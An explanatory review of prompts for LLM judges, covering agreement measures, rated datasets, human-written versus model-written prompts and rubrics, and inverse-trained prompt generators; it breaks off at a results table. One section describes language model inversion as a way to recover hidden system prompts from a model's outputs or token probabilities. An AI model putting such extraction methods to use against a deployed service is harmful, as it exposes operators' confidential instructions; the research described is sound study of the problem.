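# Automatically generated and human-written prompts for LLM judges

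## What a judging prompt is and how its quality is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares texts in place of a human rater. Developers and researchers use LLM judges to grade summaries, translations, stories and chatbot replies. These texts can't be checked against an answer key, because two summaries of the same article can both be good and share hardly a phrase. Human ratings remain the standard, but they are slow and expensive to collect. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how LLMs evaluate machine-written text, dates this line of research to 2023.

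A judging prompt is a reusable text template that tells an LLM judge what to assess, how to assess it and in what form to answer. A program inserts each new text into the template and sends the result to the model. People have written most of these templates by hand, often by adapting guidelines for human annotators, and used the same wording with every model. Small changes in wording can shift the scores considerably, so some researchers now use automated methods to generate or search for prompts, sometimes for a particular judge model. Whether these prompts are better depends on human agreement, which is how closely the judge's scores match human ratings.

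### Scoring one text or comparing two

A judge can score one text at a time, giving it a number or a verdict, or compare two texts and pick the better one. Gao and colleagues also list ranking several texts at once, answering yes-or-no questions, and marking errors from a fixed list.

Scoring takes one call to the model per text, and the scores can be measured against a fixed standard, but a 3 from the judge may not mean the same as a 3 from a human rater. Comparison avoids that problem, but the number of pairs grows quickly, with 16 summaries of the same article making 120 pairs. For comparisons and verdicts, the simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which judge and human give the same answer. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes this as treating the model as a "virtual annotator" and checking its answers against those of human annotators. Most experiments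 on who should write the prompt use scoring, which requires other measures.

### The parts of a judging prompt

Here is a short invented prompt for scoring the factual consistency of news summaries, with each part labelled.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Role | You are an experienced news editor. |
| Task description | Read the article and the summary below, then rate the summary for consistency. |
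| Criteria | A consistent summary contains only statements that follow from the article. Lower the score for invented or altered facts. |
| Procedural steps | List the claims in the summary. Look for each claim in the article. Then choose a score. |
| Scale | 1 (most claims lack support) to 5 (every claim has support). |
| Example | Article: "The council approved the bridge." Summary: "The council rejected the bridge." Score: 1. |
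| Output format | Write the score as a single whole number and nothing else. |
| Input | Article: {article} Summary: {summary} |

The words in curly brackets are slots for the program to fill. Everything else stays the same from one summary to the next.

The criteria, which many papers call the rubric, define the quality being judged and what earns a high or low score. Published prompts vary a lot in whether they include criteria, a role, steps or examples, and none of these is required. *HPSS* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the options used in earlier work. Scales run from 1–3 up to 1–100. People can write the criteria, or the judge can generate them. The judge can also generate its own procedural steps, as in G-Eval, a widely used method from 2023. The output can be a score alone or a score with an explanation before or after it. Some prompts also have the judge write a reference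 answer or draw up a checklist for the particular text. The order of the blocks can vary too. Eight such factors, with a handful of settings each, give 12,960 possible prompts for a single task, far more than anyone will try by hand.

### Authorship, fit and labels

The contrast between "automatic" and "human-written" prompts runs together three things that are worth keeping apart.

One difference between judging prompts is who or what wrote them. Human-written prompts come from people. A forward prompt comes from an ordinary instruction-tuned model (one trained to follow requests) that is asked to write a judging prompt. An inverse prompt comes from a model trained to reconstruct instructions from the judge model's outputs. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Hong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method.

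Prompts also differ in whether they were fitted to one judge model. A prompt generated or selected for one judge is a model-specific prompt, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it.

Prompt search also uses human ratings. A program tries many candidate prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with the ratings, so they must be collected before the search can start.

These properties can occur in any combination. If someone rewords a prompt by hand until one model better matches fifty human scores, the result is human-written, model-specific and dependent on labels. A forward prompt may use no labels. Hong and colleagues' inverse prompts are machine-written and model-specific, and each draws on one human-scored example. Wen and colleagues' search assembles prompts from ready-made options, some written by people, and uses half of each labelled dataset to choose among them. So if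 a searched prompt beats a human-written one, the advantage may have little to do with machine authorship and could instead come from the fit to the model or from the labels. Only a comparison that holds those two fixed can show whether machine authorship helps.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose people have scored a set of texts and the judge has scored the same texts. Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect line). Spearman's correlation, ρ (rho), is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, so that only the order of the texts counts. When no two texts tie, it reduces to

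ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of texts and dᵢ is the difference between the human rank and the judge's rank for text i. Kendall's correlation, τ (tau), also concerns order. Take every possible pair of texts, count the pairs that judge and humans put in the same order, subtract the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divide by the total number of pairs. Mean absolute error is simpler than any of these: the average gap between the judge's score and the human score, in points on the scale, ignoring direction. Lower is better.

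Take five summaries that people score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge gives them 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, so it swaps the bottom two and the top two. The rank differences are 1, −1, 0, 1 and −1, and their squares add up to 4. With n = 5,

ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

If the judge adds one point to every score, on a scale that extends above 5, its scores become 3, 2, 4, 6 and 5.

| Measure | Judge gives 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | Judge gives 3, 2, 4, 6, 5 |
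|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pearson's r | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Krippendorff's α | 0.82 | 0.64 |

The extra point changes the absolute error but not the correlations, because the order and spacing of the scores stay the same. A judge that gave 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 would have a perfect correlation and still score every summary a point too high. This hardly matters to someone who wants to know which of two systems writes better summaries, but it matters a great deal to someone who rejects every summary that scores below 4. Values from different measures are also not directly comparable, since the same five scores give 0.60 for Kendall's τ and 0.80 for two other correlations.

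Krippendorff's α (alpha), in the last row, works for any number of raters. It equals one minus the ratio of the disagreement among raters to the disagreement expected if their scores were paired at random. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table measures disagreement by squared differences between scores; other versions of α suit categories or ordered grades. Because α compares the scores themselves, it falls when one rater is more generous than another.

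Researchers often use α to measure inter-judge agreement, meaning how closely several LLM judges match one another. This is separate from agreement with humans, so Han and Kim (2026) measure the two separately in *Agreement Without Alignment*. Reporting α alongside a rank correlation can also show whether judges differ in how generously they score or in how they rank the outputs. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judge models scored the same 200 outputs on each measure. On some measures α was low, 0.42 in the worst case, and Spearman's ρ was nearly as low, which means the judges ranked the outputs differently and didn't just differ in generosity.

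For verdicts such as "met" and "not met", the usual measure is macro F1. For each verdict, precision is the share of the judge's uses of it that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that the judge finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. If physicians mark 77% of cases as met, a judge that always answers "met" agrees with them 77% of the time, but its macro F1 is only about 0.44 because its F1 for "not met" is zero. Its Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is also zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this problem in practice, with high overlap between judges in some categories but chance-corrected agreement near zero or below it.

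Two further choices can change a published figure even when the judge stays the same. The first is the level of averaging. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) tested an automatic measure of dialogue quality whose Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.42 for single replies and 1.0 for each system's average score. Averaging cancels errors on individual texts, and a perfect ranking is easier to get with only a few systems. The second choice is how to handle ties and missing answers. Scores on a five-point scale often tie, so the short formula for Spearman's ρ is no longer exact, and software computes Pearson's r on averaged ranks instead. A judge may also decline to answer. In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) show that the common ways of handling these abstentions measure different things. They recommend reporting which one was used, along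 with the scale, the level of averaging and the share of items that the figure covers.

### The datasets that recur

Testing a judging prompt requires texts that people have already rated. The same six collections appear again and again:

- **SummEval** contains summaries of 100 news articles by 16 systems; Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, had three experts and five crowd workers rate each one from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.
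- **QAGS** contains 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 239 more abstract ones from a set named XSUM, and Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, asked three crowd workers whether each sentence was consistent with its article.
- **Topical-Chat**, in the version that Mehri and Eskenazi rated for *USR*, contains 360 replies to 60 conversations, with scores from three dialogue researchers per reply on six qualities such as "natural" and "interesting".
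- **WMT-22** comes from a yearly machine translation competition, and *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023) describes its ratings: professionals mark the individual errors in each translation, and the score follows from the errors.
- **HANNA** contains 1,056 stories by people and by ten systems, which Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, had three crowd workers each rate from 1 to 5 on six criteria, among them coherence, surprise and empathy.
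- **HealthBench** includes 29,511 cases in which physicians decided whether a chatbot's reply in a medical conversation met a given criterion, as Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, describe it.

### Human raters disagree too

All of these measures treat the human rating as correct. But the people who supplied the ratings often disagreed with one another.

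| Dataset | How far the human raters agreed |
|---|---|
| SummEval | α of 0.49 for crowd workers; 0.41 for experts, 0.71 after a second round |
| QAGS | α of 0.51 (CNN/Daily Mail) and 0.34 (XSUM) |
| Topical-Chat | Spearman correlation of 0.49 to 0.72, depending on the quality |
| WMT-22, English to German | Pairwise agreement of about 0.58, from earlier ratings of the same kind |
| HANNA | Reliability of the averaged ratings between 0.28 and 0.56 |
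| HealthBench | Physicians split on 22.5% of cases |

The rows use different measures, so they can't be used to rank the datasets. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) takes the translation figure from 2021 research. The rise among the SummEval experts should be treated with some caution because they could see one another's scores in the second round.

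Disagreement between raters limits how well any judge can do, because a judge cannot predict the part of a rating that is noise, however good its prompt. Averaging several raters removes some of the noise, so a good judge can match the average better than one person matches another. By a standard result in test theory, the highest correlation a judge can expect with the averaged ratings is the square root of their reliability, provided the judge does not share the raters' errors. In HANNA, the reliability is 0.29 for coherence and 0.56 for complexity, which gives limits of about 0.54 and 0.75. These limits are rough because the reliability estimates have wide margins. Still, a correlation of 0.5 may be close to the best available on story coherence, but would leave much room for improvement on a task with more reliable ratings.

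Agreement with humans also depends on which people gave the ratings and what instructions they followed. In SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues found almost no correlation between the experts' average scores and the crowd workers', though both groups rated the same summaries under the same instructions. No judge could agree well with both groups. In translation, the ranking of automatic measures changed completely when *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) replaced the competition's original ratings with error-based ratings by professionals.

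Better raters would not remove all of this disagreement. In HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas traced only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to some physicians being stricter than others, and dropping the votes of seven outliers barely changed the disagreement rate. They found that 82% of the variation was specific to the individual case. Conversations with missing context or ambiguous phrasing had about two and a half times the odds of a split, so fuller test cases might help a little, though these problems explained only around 3% of the variation in disagreement. When GPT-4.1 acted as the judge, it reached a macro F1 of 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

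Calculating agreement also requires a rule for ties, because most HealthBench cases have only two or so raters and a one-to-one split has no majority. Han and Kim exclude ties, so their agreement figures cover about 650 of 799 test items and omit cases that divided the physicians. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* questions the assumption that each case has a single correct label. Some criteria have several sensible readings, and a rater who must choose one score may consider another just as reasonable. A judge that picks the other score is then counted as wrong.

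## Prompts written by people and prompts a model writes on request

### The usual human-written prompts

People who need a judging prompt rarely write one from scratch, because published prompts are easy to copy. Researchers often start with the prompts from MT-Bench, G-Eval or GEMBA, or with prompts modelled on direct assessment.

MT-Bench (2023) is a set of questions for chatbots. Its best-known prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge, shows it a question with two answers, and asks which answer is better. The prompt mentions general qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, but it doesn't define them or ask for separate scores. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, classes it as holistic because it produces one overall judgement. Other prompts add steps. In one from *PopAlign* (2024), a paper on training chatbots,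 the judge first writes its own answer, then compares both answers with it and picks one of five verdicts, from answer A being significantly better to answer B being significantly better.

G-Eval instead scores a text on named qualities, each with its own definition. Much of the wording comes from guidelines for human annotators. For example, a G-Eval-style prompt that Hong and colleagues reprint includes the instruction to "keep this document open while reviewing", which doesn't apply to a language model.

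G-Eval's prompt is also only partly human-written. Its developers wrote the task description and criteria, then had a model turn these into numbered steps, such as reading the article and identifying its main topic. These steps became a fixed part of the prompt. Researchers who use G-Eval as a human-written baseline are therefore testing human criteria combined with machine-written steps.

GEMBA and direct assessment come from machine translation. In direct assessment, a human rater gives each translation a score from 0 to 100. GEMBA turns the same task into a very short prompt. In the version that Hong and colleagues reprint, 0 means "no meaning preserved" and 100 means "perfect meaning and grammar". The prompt has no role or steps, and its criteria are only a few words, such as "accuracy" and "syntax". A later variant, GEMBA+, adds evaluation guidelines.

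### Asking the model for a prompt

The simplest way to automate prompt writing is to ask a model to do it. Hong and colleagues tested such prompts, called forward prompts, as a baseline for their inverse prompts, which come from a specially trained model. They gave an ordinary instruction-tuned model one text with its human scores, had it write a judging prompt, and used the same model as the judge. The models came from the open-weight LLaMA and Qwen families.

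For each task, several published human-written prompts were tried and the best result was reported. For summaries and chat replies, the prompts were G-Eval, direct assessment and a prompt that asks for one to five stars. For translations, they were GEMBA, GEMBA+ and direct assessment. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with human ratings over five sets of texts.

| Judge model | Forward prompt | Best human-written prompt | Gap |
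|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.274 | 0.386 | 0.112 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.086 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.318 | 0.391 | 0.073 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.430 | 0.512 | 0.082 |

Having a model write the prompts was enough to make them worse in these tests. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the best of several human entries could be chosen. The models were also small ones from 2024, and a stronger model might write a better prompt.

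The results behind the averages are very uneven. The next table shows the forward prompt's correlation minus that of the best human-written prompt, so a negative number means the human-written prompt had the higher correlation.

| Judge model | SummEval | QAGS (CNN/Daily Mail) | QAGS (XSUM) | Topical-Chat | WMT-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −0.142 | −0.089 | −0.309 | −0.027 | +0.008 |
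| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.059 | −0.125 | −0.285 | +0.038 | +0.003 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −0.107 | −0.027 | −0.239 | +0.034 | −0.026 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | −0.033 | −0.075 | −0.278 | −0.019 | −0.008 |

The XSUM summaries account for 55% to 67% of the total gap, depending on the model. Without them, the average gap falls to between 0.03 and 0.06. The text of the prompts suggests why the gap is so large on that set.

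### What the forward prompts asked for

For the QAGS summaries, the scored example concerned only consistency, and the human-written prompt likewise had a single criterion. The forward prompts were much broader. Qwen-2.5-7B's prompt listed five criteria (comprehensive coverage, accuracy, relevance, precision and brevity), and LLaMA-3.1-8B's listed ten, including cohesion, clear language and the omission of irrelevant details.

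The QAGS raters didn't score most of these qualities, though they are reasonable things to want from a summary. Suppose a long article about a council meeting has the summary "The council has approved a new bridge." If that is true, the summary is fully consistent but does badly on comprehensive coverage. A judge that follows Qwen's prompt should therefore give it a lower score than a QAGS rater would.

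XSUM summaries are typically a single sentence, so this problem would come up constantly. The CNN and Daily Mail summaries are longer and cover more of the article, which fits the smaller gap there. Hong and colleagues also point to the extra criteria, but they compared the prompts by reading them. Rerunning the forward prompts without those criteria would be a more direct test.

The translation results fit the same explanation. Qwen's forward prompt for WMT-22 listed eight criteria, from accuracy to punctuation, and did about as well as the best human-written prompt. Here the human score reflects overall translation quality, so a broad list is much less of a mismatch. This evidence is limited, though, because every prompt did poorly on translation. The correlations all lay between 0.23 and 0.30, so no prompt beat another by much.

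Surplus criteria can't fully explain the result. For SummEval, the scored example named all four qualities that the human raters had scored, and Qwen's forward prompt covered exactly those four, but it still lost, 0.315 to 0.374. The definitions may be the reason. Under Qwen's prompt, a consistent summary should not omit crucial details, whereas in the human guidelines the choice of important content is part of relevance. A summary that leaves out a key point would then lose marks for consistency under Qwen's prompt but not from the human raters.

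Topical-Chat is the one set where forward prompts clearly won, with two of the four models. The human-written prompt printed in the paper's appendix was a poor one. It seems to be a quick adaptation of the prompt for summaries:

- It tells the judge to rate "the conversation history and the corresponding facts", when the task is to rate a reply.
- It has no separate slot for the reply. The program presumably inserted the reply as part of the conversation, since a judge that never saw it could hardly have reached the 0.587 that Qwen-2.5-14B achieved.
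- It borrows its definition of coherence from a contest for summaries.
- It asks for scores from 1 to 5, although the scored example used a scale from 1 to 3.

Qwen's forward prompt asked about the reply and used the right scale. So "human-written" can mean anything from carefully tested guidelines to a template someone adapted in a hurry, and a model can write a better prompt than the hurried template. People also don't always produce a working prompt. In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (2025), 15 human experts and 15 LLMs wrote prompts for judging search results, and three from each group supplied unusable ones.

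### Rubrics for a single question

Hong and colleagues' prompts are templates that serve a whole dataset. Much of the 2026 research instead studies rubrics for a single question. Such a rubric is usually a list of yes-or-no items that a good answer should satisfy, and the judge's score depends on how many the answer meets. The rubric is only one part of a judging prompt, but it is the part where the forward prompts seem to have gone wrong.

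Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the largest measured gap, in *RubricBench*. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each question without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two. Most of the final rubrics have four to six items. Each judge model chose the better answer under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human preference. Guessing would give 50%.

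| Judge model | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Human rubrics outperformed model-written ones by 22 to 28 percentage points with every model. The gap was no smaller for GPT-5.1 than for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so better models had not closed it by early 2026. These figures don't cover the much stronger models released since then.

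The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult ones, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. This is why two of the models did worse than chance without a rubric. The human rubrics also took a lot of work, with three people involved in every question. The result therefore shows that careful human thought about each question helped a great deal on hard cases, but not that one reusable prompt written by a person beats one written by a model.

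A model's own rubric still beat no rubric for all seven judges, though often by only two or three points. But Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple model-written rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, another test of judges, from 55.6% to 42.9%.

### What model-written rubrics miss

Zhang and colleagues compared human and model-written rubrics item by item. Five automatic methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human items. Between 54% and 76% of the items these methods produced matched nothing in the human rubric. An unmatched item isn't necessarily wrong, but it takes up part of the total score. The method that recovered the most human items starts from broad criteria chosen by people.

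The missing items were often requirements that the question left unstated. One user asked for Java code to convert every SQL query into a query for MongoDB, another database system. This isn't realistic, so the human rubric required the answer to say so and define a workable subset. The model-written rubric took the request literally and required specific libraries that the user hadn't mentioned. As a result, the judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to handle every query over one that acknowledged its limits.

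Another user asked roughly how much $120,000 would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, but the model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3% was rated higher. Model-written rubrics had the same weakness on safety questions, where they tended to omit the need to refuse, so the judges agreed with people on only about 25% to 39% of those questions. With human rubrics, agreement was around 90% or higher.

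Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, found a similar lack of detail with a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. The model wrote rubrics for 300 medical conversations from HealthBench, and a judge scored the same answers separately with the model's rubrics and with physicians' rubrics. The two sets of scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.426.

In one conversation, a woman in labour at a rural health post asks what to do if complications arise. The physicians' rubric rewards specific advice, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first, and subtracts points for suggesting manoeuvres she could not perform on herself. The model's rubric mostly rewards urgency and advice to transfer to a better-equipped facility.

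That rubric also mistakenly assigns negative points to good behaviour in five of its ten items. For example, an answer loses five points if it "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". The judge adds up the points for each item an answer meets, so an answer that met all ten would earn 17 points, lose 17 and finish with zero. The problem was probably common, because the average score under the model's rubrics was −0.035, compared with 0.366 under the physicians'.

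Examples helped with both problems. When Dhole showed the model physicians' rubrics for randomly chosen conversations, the average score rose to 0.397, close to the physicians' figure, but the correlation reached only 0.466. Rubrics from similar conversations raised the correlation to 0.545. The model seems to have learned the format from random examples, and both the format and what to look for from similar ones.

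### Can a model improve its own rubric?

Generating more text did not help in *RubricBench*. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with 32 sampled rubrics than with four, and further rounds of refinement changed little for either model tested. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with only two items drawn at random from each human rubric, compared with 58.0% with the full rubrics it generated itself.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Rubricon* by testing draft rubrics on real answers. Their method collects answers to each question from a strong model and a weak one. GPT-5.1 writes five draft rubrics, and the method keeps the one that best separates the strong model's answers from the weak model's. It then adds items the draft missed, partly by generating deliberately bad answers and looking for faults the rubric fails to catch. Finally, it deletes items that the weak model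 passes clearly more often than the strong one, along with items that an evasive answer could satisfy.

To test the generated rubric, they ranked eight new answers to each question with it and with an expert's rubric. Across four benchmarks, the average Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.359 for a single draft, 0.408 after one round of improvement and 0.428 after two. Choosing the best of five drafts raised the single-draft figure only to 0.364. Most of the gain came from the bad answers and the final deletions.

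A correlation of 0.428 is still modest, although two experts working separately wouldn't agree perfectly either. Expert rubrics also have faults. Tkachenko and colleagues dropped one benchmark's chemistry questions because the expert criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. They also found that physicians' own answers in HealthBench did not score highly under the physicians' rubrics.

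They also tried the method on *RubricBench*, where it agreed with the human preference 59.8% of the time. That figure excludes pairs with nearly equal scores, so it isn't directly comparable with the table above, but it is far below the 82.9% that GPT-5.1 reached with human rubrics. They recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics, which still takes far less time than writing them from scratch.

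### Rubrics for research reports

Some benchmarks rely on model-written rubrics. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied one such benchmark, which tests systems that write long reports on computer science questions. Its rubrics list the points a good report should cover. In a fully automated process, a model gathers candidate points, which are then merged. To validate the rubrics, experts compared them with human-written ones and with other model-written ones.

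This task may suit a model better than the questions in *RubricBench*. A rubric for a research question has to list what is known about a topic, and a model may recall more of it than one person with limited time. The pairs in *RubricBench* more often required noticing something the user had not said, such as that an interest rate was missing or that the request was impossible.

Comparing rubrics side by side doesn't show whether they improve a judge, though. The experts assessed the rubrics themselves, and a rubric can look thorough without making a judge more accurate. For example, Qwen's five criteria for consistency would look thorough to a reader who didn't know that the human raters had scored only one of them.

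## Generating a prompt by training a model in reverse

Instruction-tuned models learn to turn instructions into answers. Someone who needs a judging prompt already knows the answer they want, a score like the one people gave, but not the instruction that would produce it. So Hong and colleagues trained models to do the reverse, reading an answer and writing an instruction that could have led to it. In most of their tests, scores produced with these inverse prompts agreed with human ratings somewhat better than scores produced with the best human-written prompt.

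### Recovering hidden prompts

Language model inversion began as a security problem. Companies often place a hidden prompt before a user's input, and someone who sees only the model's output may want to reconstruct that prompt.

*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) recovered prompts from a model's next-token probabilities, which show how likely each token (a word or word fragment) is to come next. With Llama-2 7B, it recovered 27% of prompts exactly. With the chat version of that model, it recovered 23% exactly from the probabilities but none from the text of an answer. One set of probabilities covers all 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, while an answer contains only the tokens the model picked.

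Many services don't disclose these probabilities. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) describes a way to work without them, using 64 answers to the same unknown prompt. Its method, output2prompt, recovered 21% of the chat model's prompts exactly, and the other reconstructions were usually close in meaning.

Both methods reconstruct a prompt that already exists, so researchers can check the result against the original. Human ratings don't come from a prompt, so when Hong and colleagues used inversion to write one, they could only check it by measuring how well the judge's scores then matched human scores. They also tried output2prompt on the same tasks but dropped it from the comparison because it produced meaningless repetition.

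### Training the inverse model

The training data came from Infinity-Instruct, a large public collection of instructions and answers that covers more than 20 subject areas. Hong and colleagues used a subset of about 660,000 pairs and added no rated texts from the tasks they planned to test. For each judge model they then did the following:

1. They gave the judge every instruction x from the collection and recorded its answer, ỹ = M_Instruct(x).
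2. They swapped the two, so that the answer ỹ became the input and the instruction x became the output to learn.
3. They fine-tuned the judge's base model, the version that exists before instruction tuning, to produce x when given ỹ.

The training objective is

θ̃ = argmin_θ E_(ỹ, x)∼D_Inv [ L(M(ỹ; θ), x) ]

where D_Inv is the set of swapped pairs, M is the base model, θ stands for its weights and θ̃ for the weights that training ends with. E means the average over the pairs. L is the loss, a number that is large when the model predicts the instruction badly. In ordinary fine-tuning, it is

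L = −Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | ỹ, x₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎)

so the model predicts the instruction one token at a time, given the answer and the tokens of the instruction so far. Suppose an instruction has three tokens and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.36, and the loss is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. A model that was certain of every correct token would have a loss of zero.

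This formula does not include human agreement. The inverse model learns to reconstruct instructions on any subject, including cooking, programming and evaluation, and its usefulness for generating judge prompts is a by-product.

To save memory, Hong and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Training took three passes over the data on four A100 graphics processors. This is a lot of computation for one prompt, but it is done only once for each judge model. After that, generating a prompt for a new task takes one rated example and a single generation.

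### Why the judge's own answers matter

Hong and colleagues collect answers from the judge in the first step, even though Infinity-Instruct already contains an answer to every instruction. They argue that the existing answers don't reflect how that particular judge responds, and that a prompt tailored to the judge requires its own answers.

Bayes' rule makes this argument more precise. Given enough data, the inverse model that minimises the loss is one that reproduces the probability of each instruction given the answer:

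P(x | ỹ) ∝ P_judge(ỹ | x) × P(x)

The first factor is the probability that the judge would give answer ỹ to instruction x. If the answers came from somewhere else, this factor would describe their source instead of the judge. The second factor is how common the instruction is in the collection, which doesn't depend on the judge. An inverse model is therefore more likely to generate instructions that resemble those in Infinity-Instruct, whether or not they produce accurate scores.

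Hong and colleagues came close to testing the argument in one experiment, in which they also trained inverse models on the collection's original answers and used the prompts those models generated with the same judges.

| Judge model | Best human-written prompt | Inverse prompt, original answers | Inverse prompt, judge's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.391 | 0.420 | 0.423 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.436 | 0.456 | 0.484 |

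These are average Spearman correlations with human ratings over the same five sets of texts as before. Using the judge's own answers helped Qwen noticeably but hardly changed the result for LLaMA, although LLaMA's average Pearson correlation rose from 0.405 to 0.433. For both models, the prompts from the inverse model trained on the original answers still beat the human-written ones. So training the inverse model on the judge's own answers explains only part of the advantage, and very little of it for LLaMA's Spearman correlation.

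### The black-box and white-box versions

Hong and colleagues call the procedure described so far the black-box version, meaning that the data and methods behind the judge's instruction tuning are unknown, as they are for most models. It doesn't mean that the model's weights are hidden. The method needs a base model to fine-tune, which the makers of Qwen and LLaMA publish but companies that sell access to closed models generally don't. A user of a closed judge could still collect its answers, but would have to train some other base model on them or use a prompt made for another judge.

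In the white-box version, Hong and colleagues built the judge themselves. They fine-tuned a base model on the original pairs in the usual direction to get the judge, and fine-tuned a second copy on the same pairs swapped round to get the inverse model:

judge: argmin_θ E_(x, y)∼D_SFT [ L(M(x; θ), y) ]

inverse model: argmin_θ E_(y, x)∼D_Inv [ L(M(y; θ), x) ]

Here y is the collection's original answer, D_SFT is the original set of pairs, and D_Inv is now that set with inputs and outputs swapped. This method doesn't require new answers, because the judge has learned to imitate the original ones. The drawback is that these home-made judges had much less training than the official versions, which also went through reinforcement learning and other refinements.

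### One example from start to finish

For the QAGS summaries, the rated example is a news report about a trial in Sheffield, in which eight men denied sexually abusing three girls. The one-sentence summary reports that the mother of one of the girls told the court her daughter's character had changed, but it clumsily describes the daughter as "accused of being sexually abused". The human consistency score is 0.667, presumably because two of the three crowd workers accepted the sentence.

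The inverse model takes an answer as its input, so the example has to look like an answer. Hong and colleagues wrote an opening line for this purpose. It begins "Based on the detailed evaluation guideline and format requirement you provided", then announces an evaluation of consistency with a score between 0 and 1. The article, the summary and the score follow in JSON, a standard format for structured data. In symbols, the inverse model receives the opening line E_T, the content cₜ and the human rating rₜ, and it writes a prompt for that content:

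p(cₜ) = M_Inverse(E_T, cₜ, rₜ)

The inverse model for Qwen-2.5-7B produced a prompt that assigns the judge a role and instructs it to check each sentence of the summary against the article and give a score from 0 to 1. Such a prompt usually includes the example's article and summary, since it is an instruction to evaluate that one summary. A program replaces these two texts with the slots {article} and {summary}, which turns the prompt into a template.

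Now suppose there is a new article about a council meeting, with the summary "The council has approved a new bridge." The program puts both into the slots and sends the result to the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model, which returns a score:

r̂ᵢ = M_Instruct(p(cᵢ))

The inverse model is not used in this last step because it was trained to write instructions, not to follow them. Qwen-2.5-7B's scores for the XSUM summaries had a Spearman correlation of 0.524 with the human scores when it used the inverse prompt, and 0.483 when it used the best human-written prompt.

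The other tasks follow the same pattern. The Topical-Chat example is a reply about the "hamburger button" on websites, with four human scores on a scale from 1 to 3, including 1.67 for naturalness and 1 for being grounded in the supplied fact. The translation example is a sentence about the Yongle Emperor with a score of 95.33 out of 100.

The opening line is itself a hand-written prompt, so Hong and colleagues overstate slightly when they say that their method removes the need for manual prompt engineering. The line names the quality to assess, gives the range of scores, and implies that the missing instruction contained a detailed guideline. They also worded it differently for different tasks. They tested the effect of removing the numbers, as described below, but didn't report what happens when the rest of the line changes.

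### Gains over human-written prompts

The paper's headline gains, 33% for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 38% for Qwen-2.5-7B, are measured against forward prompts, which were the weakest of the three kinds. The gains over human-written prompts are much smaller.

| Judge model | Best human-written prompt | Inverse prompt | Gain over human-written | Gain over forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
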